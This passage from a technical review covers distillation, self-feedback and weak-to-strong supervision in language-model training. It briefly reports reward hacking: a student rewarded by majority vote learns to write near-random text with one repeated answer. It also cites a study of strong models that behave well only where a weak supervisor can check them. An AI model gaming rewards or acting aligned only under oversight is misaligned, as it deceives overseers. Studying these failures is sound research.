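In the middle row, the teacher often followed the student's mistake. The share of its continuations that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. In the marble problem, for example, a teacher that would get 260 by itself will probably write "180" after "160 + 20 =", because that is the correct sum. Length alone doesn't explain the drop in this row, because the teacher did well at every point of the right attempts.

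A student that copied the teacher perfectly from the last cut would reach the right answer only 29% of the time. The limit for an imitating student therefore varies within an attempt and can fall far below the teacher's score on the problem. Wrong attempts supplied 61% of the training tokens, and 53% of those tokens, about a third of the total, came at points where the teacher would succeed less than a fifth of the time.

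The teacher's scores on wrong attempts can still be useful. For example, a teacher that would answer 180 can discourage an arithmetic slip along the way. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* compared the updates from distillation with an estimate of the ideal update and found that they agreed more on wrong attempts than on right ones. On right attempts the student already does well, and the teacher's signal tends to be noisy.

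One remedy is to ignore the teacher's scores when it can't finish the student's attempt correctly. *Knowing When to Teach* (2026) tests this by having the teacher continue from a chosen point in the attempt and checking whether it reaches the right answer. Like other outcome checks, this leaves some attempts without usable scores.

### Errors the teacher can still point out

The same teacher could often identify the errors it went on to follow. When the researchers asked it to list the mistakes in the partial solutions, without showing it the reference answer, 73% to 81% of the mistakes it listed were real. The share was almost the same where the teacher hardly ever recovered (73%) as where it nearly always did (74%). Another Qwen3 model, which had the reference answer, judged whether the listed mistakes were real. It was fairly lenient, since it also accepted steps that only repeated or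 built on an earlier mistake.

These percentages measure precision (the share of listed errors that are real), not how many errors the teacher missed. Suppose 100 attempts each contain one error, and a teacher lists 20 errors, of which 15 are real. Its precision is 75%, but it has missed 85 errors.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) measured how many errors teachers notice. Three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters judged whether partial solutions were correct so far. Even when shown a worked solution, they rejected only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty ones. Unreadable replies counted as failures, which probably made the models look somewhat worse than they were. The two studies used different models and questions, so their figures can't be combined, but a teacher with high precision can still miss many errors.

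### Rewriting the attempt after a critique

The October study's method, CriticOPD, uses the teacher's critiques to make the teacher's scores more reliable. It applies ordinary on-policy distillation to correct attempts. For a wrong attempt, the teacher receives the reference answer, quotes each faulty sentence and suggests a fix.

In the marble problem, the teacher would quote "160 + 20 = 180" and point out that the sum leaves out the first jar. The student keeps its attempt up to and including the last faulty step, reads the critique and the reference answer, and writes a new ending, such as "But the first jar holds another 80, so the total is 260." The teacher scores this ending with the critique in its input. The student then trains on the ending without the critique, whereas Critique-Guided Distillation keeps the critique in the student's input. Only the new ending counts towards the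 loss, so the student learns to recover from the faulty step without being trained to produce it.

In a test on 161 wrong attempts, the teacher's success rate three-quarters of the way through the ending was 14% for the original and 67% for the rewrite. Part of this difference presumably arose because the critique included the answer. The critique also made the scores more informative. At the point of the error, scoring favored a correction over a continuation of the mistake by 0.24 per token without the critique and 1.47 with it.

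The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Student | Before training | On-policy distillation | CriticOPD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.43 | 34.80 | 38.86 | 68.16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.07 | 50.08 | 54.65 | 68.16 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 27.47 | 54.69 | 57.23 | 74.57 |

The Qwen results are averages over three training runs, which varied little, while the OLMo result comes from a single run. For the Qwen students, the best competing method, in which the teacher briefly takes over the writing, came within a point of CriticOPD. All the students still scored well below their teachers.

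The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time, using single runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter student.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full CriticOPD | 54.57 |
| Critique without the reference answer | 53.72 |
| Critique without the answer, teacher writes the new ending | 53.06 |
| Critique without the answer, teacher scores without seeing it | 52.53 |
| Generic request to check the work and redo it | 53.11 |
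| Reference answer without a critique | 48.67 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 50.18 |

Removing the critique lowered the score by 5.90 points, while removing the reference answer lowered it by only 0.85. With the reference answer alone, the student did worse than with ordinary distillation, probably because it learned to state the answer without deriving it.

The 5.90-point figure overstates the value of the critique's explanations, because the generic request kept two-thirds of the gain over ordinary distillation. The teacher's critique still determined where the rewrite began in that version, so finding the error may have mattered more than explaining it. The critique's content does seem to help, since the full critique beat the generic request by 1.78 points over three runs. The 0.85-point figure understates the value of the reference answer, because every version used the answer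 to pick out the wrong attempts and showed it to the teacher writing the critique.

CriticOPD also made the student's answers about twice as long, averaging 10,200 tokens compared with 5,300. If answers longer than 8,000 tokens count as wrong, the student does worse than one trained with ordinary distillation. Length doesn't explain the whole gain, because the student trained with the generic request wrote answers of about the same length. The student became better at recovering from its own wrong attempts, but only by about 2 percentage points on average. The researchers didn't train a student on deliberately worse critiques, so the study doesn't show how much the gain depends on the critiques' accuracy.

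### Does showing the teacher the answer lift the bound?

If the teacher's accuracy at solving problems limits the student's gain, a developer could raise that limit by showing the teacher the solution during training. Researchers call such material privileged information. Many use a copy of the student as the teacher, so the teacher's main advantage is seeing the solution.

The solution does help the teacher solve problems and recover from errors. Qiu and Agarwal tested this on problems that each model had failed in 12 attempts, and on partial solutions that ended in an error. The table gives success rates in percent.

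| Model | Hard problems, without solution | Hard problems, with solution | Recovery from an error, without solution | Recovery from an error, with solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.9 | 40.5 | 48.5 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 58.6 | 63.0 | 88.5 |

But the solution didn't reliably help the models recognise errors, and the 4B and 8B models flagged fewer errors with it than without. A model can recover by using the solution to solve the problem again, without working out what the student did wrong. On the hard problems, a third of the improved answers closely reproduced the provided solution.

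The students gained little from their teachers' access to the solutions. The largest gains came when the teacher used Qwen3's thinking mode and the student didn't. After 100 training steps, students whose teachers saw only the problem outscored students whose teachers also saw the solution by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points for the three model sizes, although the smallest gap could be chance. The students seem to have learned mainly from the teacher's thinking mode. Solutions were sometimes useful, however. In a setting where the standard method left students 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting scores, a variant that discounts the part of the signal that comes from the solution alone left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above.

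Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*. To find an error, a model has to compare the student's attempt with the solution step by step. A teacher writes out that comparison when it writes a critique, but not when it only scores tokens.

They tested this on wrong attempts at logic puzzles and mathematics problems in which other models had marked the errors. For each attempt, they measured how much the solution changed the teacher's token probabilities just after the first error, compared with places where the student had made no mistake. They then repeated the test with a critique in place of the solution. The table shows results for the hardest mathematics problems, in standard deviations. Zero means the teacher's probabilities changed no more after an error than after a correct sentence.

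| Model that wrote and scored the attempt | With the solution | With its own critique | With GPT-5.2's critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Olmo-3-7B | −0.01 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The critics had the same solution as the scoring teachers, so GPT-5.2's critiques worked better because GPT-5.2 was better at using that solution. It quoted a passage within five sentences of a real error in 57% to 67% of attempts, compared with 18% to 21% for Qwen3-1.7B. In one logic puzzle, Qwen3-1.7B listed five "errors", described most of them as correct, and then copied the reference answer.

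A small training experiment gave a less clear-cut result. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model solved 50.9% of larger puzzles. Adding a teacher that saw the solution raised this to 56.7%, even though seeing the solution barely changes the teacher's scores at errors. Adding critiques as well raised it to 59.3% with the student as its own critic and 60.6% with GPT-5-mini, the better critic, a difference of only 1.3 points.

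*Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit from written diagnoses. The researchers trained a model to write programs in an unfamiliar language, with a copy of the model as the teacher. When the teacher received only the raw feedback on failed programs and any successful attempts, the student reached 0.6% accuracy. When the teacher also received written reflections on the failures and a growing list of lessons, the student reached 35.8%.

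### Shortcuts and leaks

A teacher that knows the answer can still make its student worse. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempt 725 competition problems eight times each. The model solved 76.4% of them at least once without help, 95.9% when shown the full solution and 99.4% when shown a plan of the solution. Students trained by teachers with either kind of help solved 56% of the AIME 2025 problems at least once in eight attempts, down from 66% before training. This contradicts the simplest reading of the quality bound, under which such accurate teachers should have been excellent.

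That drop is only three problems, and in the paper's main comparison the same kind of training left the AIME 2025 score unchanged. The students' answers are stronger evidence of a problem. Some answers referred to "the given solution" when the student had only the question. The students had apparently learned to write as if they could see material that only the teacher had.

To see where this came from, Du and colleagues let the teacher write a few more tokens at points where it strongly disagreed with the student. In this test, the private material was a diagram of the solution's steps. Within 16 tokens of these points, the teacher referred openly to the diagram 507 times and showed signs of correcting an error 64 times. About 3% of tokens accounted for just over half of the total gap between teacher and student, so such disagreements have a large effect on training.

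To fix this, they show the teacher only the steps the student has already reached and the next ones it could take. They also give less weight to scores that seem to depend on private material. The teacher with less information taught at least as well, and probably better. Its student solved 72.5% of problems on four competitions, compared with 65.9% for ordinary self-distillation, a difference of eight problems out of 120.

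Written guidance can have the same problem. In *SocraticPO* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the teacher comments on a wrong answer instead of scoring tokens, and the student tries again during reinforcement learning. The student gets a smaller reward for a right answer after help than for one it finds alone. On four sets of science questions, a 4-billion-parameter student averaged 73.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning, 75.0% with itself as the teacher, and 76.2% with a 27-billion-parameter teacher.

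In most of Liu and colleagues' tests, giving the teacher the reference answer made the student worse. They suggest two reasons. The teacher may leak hints even when told not to, and it may work backwards from the answer instead of examining the student's reasoning. In chemistry, however, an 8-billion-parameter model that taught itself did better with the answer.

Reducing the reward for answers given after help mattered even more. When these answers earned the full reward, the average fell to 71.9% with the student as its own teacher and to 70.6% with the larger teacher, both below ordinary reinforcement learning. The stronger teacher did more harm, presumably because its help let the student earn rewards more easily without learning to solve the problems alone.

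### Verified corrections that didn't carry over

Checking the corrections doesn't guarantee that the student will learn to use them. Qiu and Agarwal tested this in a pilot with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.6 Sol marked an error in each wrong attempt and wrote an instruction for repairing it. The teacher then continued from the error, with access to the instruction and the worked solution. The researchers kept only continuations that reached the right answer and made sense to a reader without that access.

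They replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the ordinary self-distillation updates with supervised fine-tuning on these corrections. The more corrections the students trained on, the better they predicted the corrections to new problems. But when the students had to continue from an error on their own, all three versions did worse than ordinary self-distillation. Training only on corrections also lowered the average score on five competitions by 7.3 points for the 4B model and 2.4 points for the 8B model, compared with the untrained models.

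The pilot tested recovery on only 25 problems for one model and 20 for the other, and the untrained models already solved 86% to 92% of them, so there was little room for improvement. It is still a useful counterexample to the idea that accurate data is enough. CriticOPD's students did improve at recovering, but their training differed in several ways. For example, they wrote their own corrections and learned from token scores. In CriticOPD's own test, scores fell only 0.66 points when the teacher wrote the ending, so authorship probably isn't the main reason for the difference.

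### Where the teacher's advantage lies

Li and colleagues looked for the places in a solution where a stronger model gains its advantage over a weaker one. Their teacher was the same 4-billion-parameter model as in the CriticOPD study, and their student was Qwen3-1.7B before any distillation. The two models ranked different next tokens highest at 14% of positions. At some of these positions, the researchers replaced the student's token with the teacher's and had the student continue from there.

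On ten problems that the teacher solved in all four tries and the student in none, one replacement raised the success rate only slightly, from 9.9% to 11.3%. Letting the teacher write 128 tokens added about 17 percentage points, and letting it finish the solution added about 80.

That last figure implies that the teacher recovered from roughly 90% of these failed attempts, far more than the 29% at the last cut in the CriticOPD study. The ten problems were easy for the teacher, and the handovers came throughout the attempts instead of near the end. Recoverability figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the problems and cut points were chosen.

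Many replacements together made a large difference. The next table shows results on 200 randomly chosen problems, with replacements at random points of disagreement.

| Tokens replaced per attempt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4% |
| About 23 | 36.1% |
| About 103 | 52.0% |
| About 157 | 57.3% |
| About 408 | 74.5% |
| Teacher alone | 76.9% |

Choosing the positions where the models disagreed most was more efficient than choosing at random, giving accuracy 15 to 18 points higher with about 25 replacements per attempt. Choosing positions where the teacher's preferred next token was a word such as "wait" or "but" made the student write more such words afterwards, but did not clearly improve accuracy over random replacements.

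The teacher's advantage on these problems was therefore spread over many small choices, which helps explain why a student can learn so much from a score for every token. But the replacements also carried over the teacher's errors. On problems that the student could solve and the teacher couldn't, they cut the student's successes from five to three in 16 attempts. The sample is tiny, but the result is what we would expect if the teacher's own ability limits what its token choices can add.

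Training didn't pass on all of this advantage. By the end of on-policy distillation, the student agreed with the teacher at only 35.5% of the points where they had originally disagreed, and new disagreements had appeared elsewhere. Accuracy also didn't always rise with agreement.

### When a better solver is not a better teacher

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a higher-scoring teacher isn't enough in on-policy distillation either. The teacher must also reason in a way compatible with the student's reasoning and have abilities the student hasn't already seen in training.

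The gain also depends on whether the student is learning a procedure or facts. In artificial tasks, *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) found that students learned a new procedure with more than 95% accuracy, but never got much beyond 30% when the answers depended on facts they didn't know. A more accurate teacher would not have helped with the facts, because the teacher was already confident about the correct digits while the student kept spreading its probability over several candidates.

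*Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that a better solver is not always a better teacher. A Qwen3-4B teacher led its student by 48.5 points when both started from the problem, but by only 9.9 points when both continued from a point 90% of the way through the student's attempts. Adapting the teacher to the student's partial solutions raised the lead at that point to 35.2 points. The adapted teacher solved fewer problems from scratch than the original teacher, but its student improved more.

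A teacher therefore has separate accuracies for solving a problem, continuing someone else's attempt and criticising that attempt, and none of these alone determines the quality bound. For on-policy distillation, a developer would probably learn more from testing a teacher on the student's unfinished, incorrect attempts than from the teacher's benchmark score.

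## Self-improvement without a stronger teacher

Self-feedback means critiques and corrections that a model writes for its own answers. It lets developers keep training a student after the teacher's feedback runs out, or train a model that has no stronger teacher. Two results give reason to doubt that it works. GPT-4 repaired only 8.0% of its own wrong MATH solutions, and Wang and colleagues' student did worse when it critiqued its own answers at test time.

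### From GPT-4 Turbo's feedback to self-feedback

In 2024, Hu and colleagues tried a two-stage method called Self-Refinement Tuning on three Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the first stage, the 7B model answered 25,000 requests, and GPT-4 Turbo critiqued and improved the answers. About 22,000 of these examples passed the filters. All three models then learned to write an answer, a critique of it and an improved version in one sequence. The two larger models therefore learned from critiques of a smaller model's mistakes.

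GPT-4 Turbo supplied no feedback in the second stage. The students answered 75,000 new requests, then critiqued, revised and scored their own answers. They then underwent preference training on about 63,000 pairs in which the revision had scored higher than the original answer.

The table shows each student's average over four tests and its accuracy as a judge, measured by how often it gave the higher score to the answer people had preferred in 500 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on 78.9% of such pairs.

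| Student | Average before training | After GPT-4 Turbo's feedback | After self-feedback | Agreement with people before self-feedback | Agreement after self-feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 50.7 | 54.4 | 53.4 | 74.4% | 68.2% |
| 13B | 56.9 | 60.9 | 62.5 | 72.2% | 68.9% |
| 70B | 70.4 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 72.8% | 72.3% |

Self-feedback helped the 13B and 70B students and hurt the 7B student. The 7B student also became a clearly worse judge, while the 13B student's judgement seems to have slipped and the 70B student's hardly changed. Poor judgement may not explain why the 7B student got worse, because it was at least as good a judge as the others before self-feedback, and the 13B student gained the most despite its apparent decline in judgement. That decline may be a side effect of preference training, which gave the students no more practice at scoring answers.

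One of the four tests is AlpacaEval, in which a GPT-4 model compares the student's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The other three have fixed answers. On those three, the 7B student's average rose from 43.0% to 44.3% with GPT-4 Turbo's feedback, then fell to 42.9% with self-feedback. Self-feedback raised the 13B student's average by 1.2 points and the 70B student's by 0.7.

The biggest gains were on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the 70B student's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.6% to 20.2% and then to 25.8%. But GPT-4 Turbo was the teacher, the opponent and the judge, so the student had been trained toward its judge's preferences. The student's answers also became 60% longer in the first stage and another 8% longer in the second, and judges often favor longer answers. Length can't explain all of the gains, though, because self-feedback raised the 13B student's win rate from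 12.6% to 15.9% while its answers became slightly shorter.

The trained students also revised each answer once at test time, and their scores are for the revised answers. Some of the gain over the original models therefore comes from writing a second draft, which roughly doubles the output length.

### Better refinements and the plateau after one round

To test whether the quality of the corrections matters, Hu and colleagues trained students on sets of 2,000 refinements that GPT-4 Turbo had scored 6, 7 or 8 out of 10. Students of all three sizes did better with higher-scoring refinements, as the quality bound would predict. But a GPT-4 model also graded the students, so the gains may partly reflect students learning to write the kind of answers that GPT-4 scores highly.

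The written feedback also helped. The 13B student's win rate on the original AlpacaEval was 88.7% with the full feedback and 83.6% without any. Training on the refinements alone gave about the same win rate as training without feedback (84.2%).

Refining answers more than once barely helped, even when GPT-4 Turbo did the refining. On 1,000 of the 7B model's answers, the average score GPT-4 Turbo gave rose from 5.42 to 6.93 after one round and 7.04 after two, then fell to 6.91 after three and 6.85 after four. GPT-4 Turbo scored its own refinements, so this shows only that it stopped improving the answers by its own standard. They may still have had faults it didn't detect.

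### The gap between judging and generating

When a student selects its own training data, it can improve only if its judgement separates good answers from bad ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the answers a model accepts minus the accuracy of all its answers. This is the earlier formula for filtered data, applied to the model's own answers, minus their accuracy p:

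gap = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f) − p.

If the student learns to reproduce the accepted answers faithfully, its gain in that round equals the gap. The gap is positive whenever the model accepts a larger share of its right answers (s) than of its wrong ones (f).

A model's accuracy at judging answers isn't directly comparable to its accuracy at generating them, although people often say that it has to judge better than it generates. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are right, and it accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Only 88% of its judgements are correct, but 96% of the answers it accepts are right. If a model is right 10% of the time and rejects nine in ten answers at random, 82% of its judgements are correct, but on average still only 10% of the answers it accepts are right.

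Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a model may judge answers better than it writes them. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes self-improvement as narrowing this gap, which makes the model more likely to write answers it can already recognise as good. In this view, training brings out ability the model already has, so less gain remains as training continues. A mathematical model in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) predicts that improvement slows as the gap shrinks and may stop before the gap closes.

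Sampling more answers doesn't make up for poor judgement. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated a judge picking the best of N answers. If the judge's scores correlate at ρ with true quality, the expected gain is ρ times the gain from a perfect judge. With a correlation of 0.5, the judge got only half of the possible gain even when choosing from 4,096 answers.

### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

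Song and colleagues measured the gap in models that had only general training. The smallest models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B, solved some school and competition mathematics problems but had no positive gap on them with almost every method of judging. Among larger models, the gap relative to the room left for improvement grew with training compute.

The gap also depended on the type of task. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of a set of small sudoku puzzles, but about 26% of the solutions it accepted were right. The 7B version had no gap on the same puzzles, so even an easy check requires some reasoning ability. The 72B model answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and its gap there was below one percentage point.

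Song and colleagues then trained four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, over several rounds. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. The models' answers also became less varied. The models became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts.

In newer models, the gap can be small from the start. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from a judge in the same model family, and most from a judge in another family. Judges accepted more wrong answers the more their own solutions resembled the ones they were checking.

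Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which reason at length before answering, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while reasoning. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for older Llama and Qwen models. Counting phrases is a crude measure, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, training a model to reason well narrows the gap that later self-improvement would need.

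*Hard2Verify* (2025) found a more hopeful result on hard, open-ended mathematics problems. Three models judged the steps in their own solutions correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. But a model that got 30% of its steps right could score 70% as a judge by rejecting every step, so a higher score for judging doesn't guarantee that the judgments are useful.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a gap between recognising facts and recalling them. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and the models consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real facts. They could neither recall nor recognise the details of thinly covered events. For somewhat better covered events, they could recognise details that they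 couldn't recall.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the near-zero gap on trivia. Davidson and colleagues showed the models the right answer and asked whether it was correct. A student that selects from its own answers gains nothing from being able to recognise a right answer it never writes.

They also found that after they changed a fact in the training data, the models gave the new answer but still judged the old one correct as well. If such a model checked its own training data, it would approve outdated answers.

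### How errors build up over rounds

Suppose a student answers the marble problem many times. It gets the correct total, 260, in 60% of its attempts. In another 20%, it leaves out the first jar and gets 180. The other 20% are scattered wrong totals caused by slips. When it checks its answers, it accepts 90% of the 260s and 30% of the scattered totals. It also accepts 90% of the 180s, because it leaves out the first jar when checking too. In each round, it trains on the answers it accepted and learns to produce them in the same proportions.

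Suppose a second student is the same except that it accepts every answer of 180, perhaps because a solution with one fewer jar is easier to follow. The table shows what happens to both students.

| Rounds of training | Right answers, student that accepts 90% of 180s | Right answers, student that accepts all 180s | Share of its answers the second student accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 80% |
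| 1 | 69% | 68% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 69% | 91% |
| 3 | 74% | 68% | 93% |
| 5 | 75% | 64% | 94% |
| 7 | 75% | 59% | 94% |
| 10 | 75% | 51% | 95% |

The first student soon stops making slips and then levels off at 75% accuracy, much as Song and colleagues' models stopped improving after two or three rounds. Its systematic error rises from 20% to 25% of its answers. The second student improves for two rounds, but by the seventh it is worse than when it started.

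Both students have a positive gap at the start, so measuring it once wouldn't distinguish them. The second student's approval of its own answers also keeps rising while its accuracy falls. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a milder version in systems that repeatedly revise their answers, where the judge's scores rise while accuracy stays flat.

Errors can build up even without training. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it revised its answers over several rounds, while a majority vote over independent attempts became more accurate. Each revision started from the previous draft, so mistakes in that draft could cause mistakes in the next. GPT-OSS-20B was among the models most prone to this, so others may lose less accuracy.

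A second round of self-generated data doesn't always do harm, however. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) trained students on corrections of failed solutions, then added a second round for problems where the first correction had failed. The results were mixed with 8,000 training examples, but with 10,000, scores rose by 7.1 points on AIME 2024 and 10.0 points on AIME 2025, a gain of only two or three problems on each test. The second round also required some way of telling which corrections had failed, and the students in the marble example have only their own judgement for that.

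### Self-feedback compared with outside feedback

*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback from the student with feedback from a stronger model. A Qwen2.5-7B student answered multiple-choice chemistry questions. Either GPT-5 mini or the student then wrote a few short instructions about the main error. A copy of the student read these instructions and scored the student's answer token by token. The student trained on those scores without seeing the instructions.

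With self-feedback at its best settings, the student gained as much accuracy as it did from supervised fine-tuning on the reference solutions, about 36 points. A stronger critic therefore doesn't seem to have been necessary. When Zuin and colleagues switched the training loss from reverse to forward KL divergence, which puts more weight on tokens the scoring copy favors but the student rarely writes, the student learned more from self-feedback and less from GPT-5 mini's feedback.

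These results fit two comparisons from the previous section, where replacing the student's own critiques with a stronger model's added only 1.2 and 1.3 points. In both, the student also received rewards for right answers.

But both feedback writers in the chemistry experiment could see the reference solution, so neither had to work out the answer. The experiment shows that a student can turn a known solution into useful feedback, but it doesn't test whether the student can find its own mistakes without one. It also covers only one subject and one student, with two training runs per setting.

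Zuin and colleagues also tried arithmetic in base nine, where 8 + 1 is written as 10. In preliminary runs with feedback from GPT-5 mini, the more capable critic, the student gained little accuracy, and GPT-5 mini had trouble recognizing that the reference solutions were right. The researchers continued with self-feedback alone.

The copy that scores the answers can stay fixed or follow the student as it changes. If it follows, it picks up both what the student has learned and the student's new mistakes. On chemistry, a fixed copy worked best with either kind of feedback. When the copy moved a quarter of the way towards the student at every step, the student ended up less accurate than before training. Moving that fast did little harm when the copy saw the full reference solution instead of feedback, presumably because the solution kept the scores tied to the right answer.

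### What outcome rewards add

An outcome reward depends on whether the final answer is right, so the standard for earning it stays the same as the student changes. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared such rewards with rewards based on the student's own majority vote. For the majority vote, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each problem 32 times, and every attempt that matched the most common answer earned a reward of 1.

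At first, the student improved about as fast as one rewarded for correct answers. On two of the three training sets, their best scores were also about the same. On the third, which had about 17,000 competition problems, the student peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the level the other student eventually reached. Its accuracy then collapsed, while the student rewarded for correct answers kept improving.

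After the collapse, the student wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. This earned the highest possible reward because all 32 attempts agreed.

The early success may make the majority vote look more effective than it is. The same Qwen model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random scores, so it can improve for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reward.

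*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that this rise and fall is common. Every method it tested that rewarded a model for internal signals eventually made the model worse, and only the timing differed. Rewards based on checks that are easier than the task produced steady improvement without a collapse. A reward therefore doesn't always need a human answer key, as long as the student can't earn it simply by agreeing with itself.

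Outcome rewards can also teach the student things its own judgement would reject. If the correct answer is 260 but the student usually answers 180, a majority vote trains it towards 180, while a reference answer rewards the occasional 260. Shafayat and colleagues point out that even a small set of problems with known answers is enough to show when to stop training, before the collapse.

### Students stronger than any available teacher

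The most capable models have no stronger teacher, and people may be unable to check their hardest work. In 2023, OpenAI studied this problem through weak-to-strong training, in which a weak model stands in for human supervisors. GPT-4 learned from GPT-2's labels and outperformed GPT-2.

Weak labels become less useful on tasks that are too hard for the weak model, because it gets many answers wrong. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* also cites a 2025 study of a more worrying failure, in which strong models behaved well on requests the weak supervisor understood but remained misaligned on other requests.

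A weak model can also help a stronger one by acting as its pupil instead of its supervisor. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?*, had GPT-4o write 256 solutions to each of 181 MATH problems. They showed each solution to GPT-4o mini as a worked example, then tested GPT-4o mini on three variants of the same problem with different numbers. When choosing GPT-4o's final answer, they gave more weight to the solutions that helped GPT-4o mini more. This raised accuracy to 96.7%, from 91.7% with a plain majority vote.

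The method found some right answers that GPT-4o gave too rarely to win a vote. But the researchers needed to know the answers to the variants, and in another test the method helped only on problems for which they could find close matches.

### What a weak critic's comments add

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* tests whether a weak model can supply comments more easily than labels. The strong model answers, the weak model comments, and the strong model revises. In one test, Qwen3-1.7B commented on Qwen3-8B's answers to 60 AIME problems. The critic could solve only 40% of the problems itself, but the 8B model's accuracy rose from 71.67% to 75.00%.

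That is two more problems out of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favors the critic, because the 8B model got two tries with the comments and only one without them. Isolating the effect of the comments would have required a control in which the model revised its answers without them.

They did vary the quality of the comments in tests of a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model with a smaller Phi-4 as its critic. Using the known answers, they picked a comment after which a wrong answer had become right (the "best") or a right answer had become wrong (the "worst"). They then reused that comment for all 16 of the strong model's attempts at the same problem. The table shows how often at least one of the 16 final answers was right.

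| Comments | GPQA Diamond (science) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| A new comment on each attempt | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Best comment, reused | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| Random comment, reused | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Worst comment, reused | 83.3% | 88.0% |

On the science questions, bad comments wiped out the benefit of revising. With only four attempts, they lowered the success rate to 68%, from 75% without any comments. On IFEval, revising with even the worst comments raised the strong model's score by about ten points over no revision, nearly four-fifths of the gain from new comments. Having a second try seems to have mattered more there than what the critic wrote.

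### Training on a weak critic's comments

The training method is a form of on-policy distillation in which the strong model is its own teacher. It has four steps:

1. The strong model answers each question eight times.
2. The weak model comments on every answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer using the comment. The method keeps a comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment meets a rubric for relevance and usefulness.
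4. A copy of the strong model reads the comment and gives its probability for each token of the original answer. The strong model, which doesn't see the comment, trains to match those probabilities.

The cycle then repeats with new answers and new comments, so the feedback keeps up with the mistakes the strong model is currently making.

In the instruction-following experiment, the 14B Phi-4 model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still at 68.7% at the end of training. The science result is weaker. A 4B Qwen3 model trained on 129 questions with comments from a 1.7B model, and its accuracy on 121 other questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end. The peak was chosen using the same 121 questions, so 42.7% is probably a little high.

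A bigger problem is that the filter decides which comments to keep by checking the revised answers against reliable labels, but the method is meant for tasks where such labels may not exist. A developer who has them could also reward the strong model directly for right answers. The paper's main training results compare each model only with its own starting point, so they don't show whether the weak critic improves on direct reward.

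The filter can also keep comments that didn't improve the answer. It doesn't require the original answer to be wrong, so a comment on a correct answer passes the outcome check if the revision is still correct. Only the rubric can then remove it.

The experiments therefore show that a weak model's comments can be useful when someone can check the results. A fairer test of oversight would use the correct answers only to measure the outcome, not to filter the revisions. The strong model, the weak critic or another judge without access to the answers would then have to choose the better revisions, and the gain would again depend on how well that judge could tell right answers from wrong ones.
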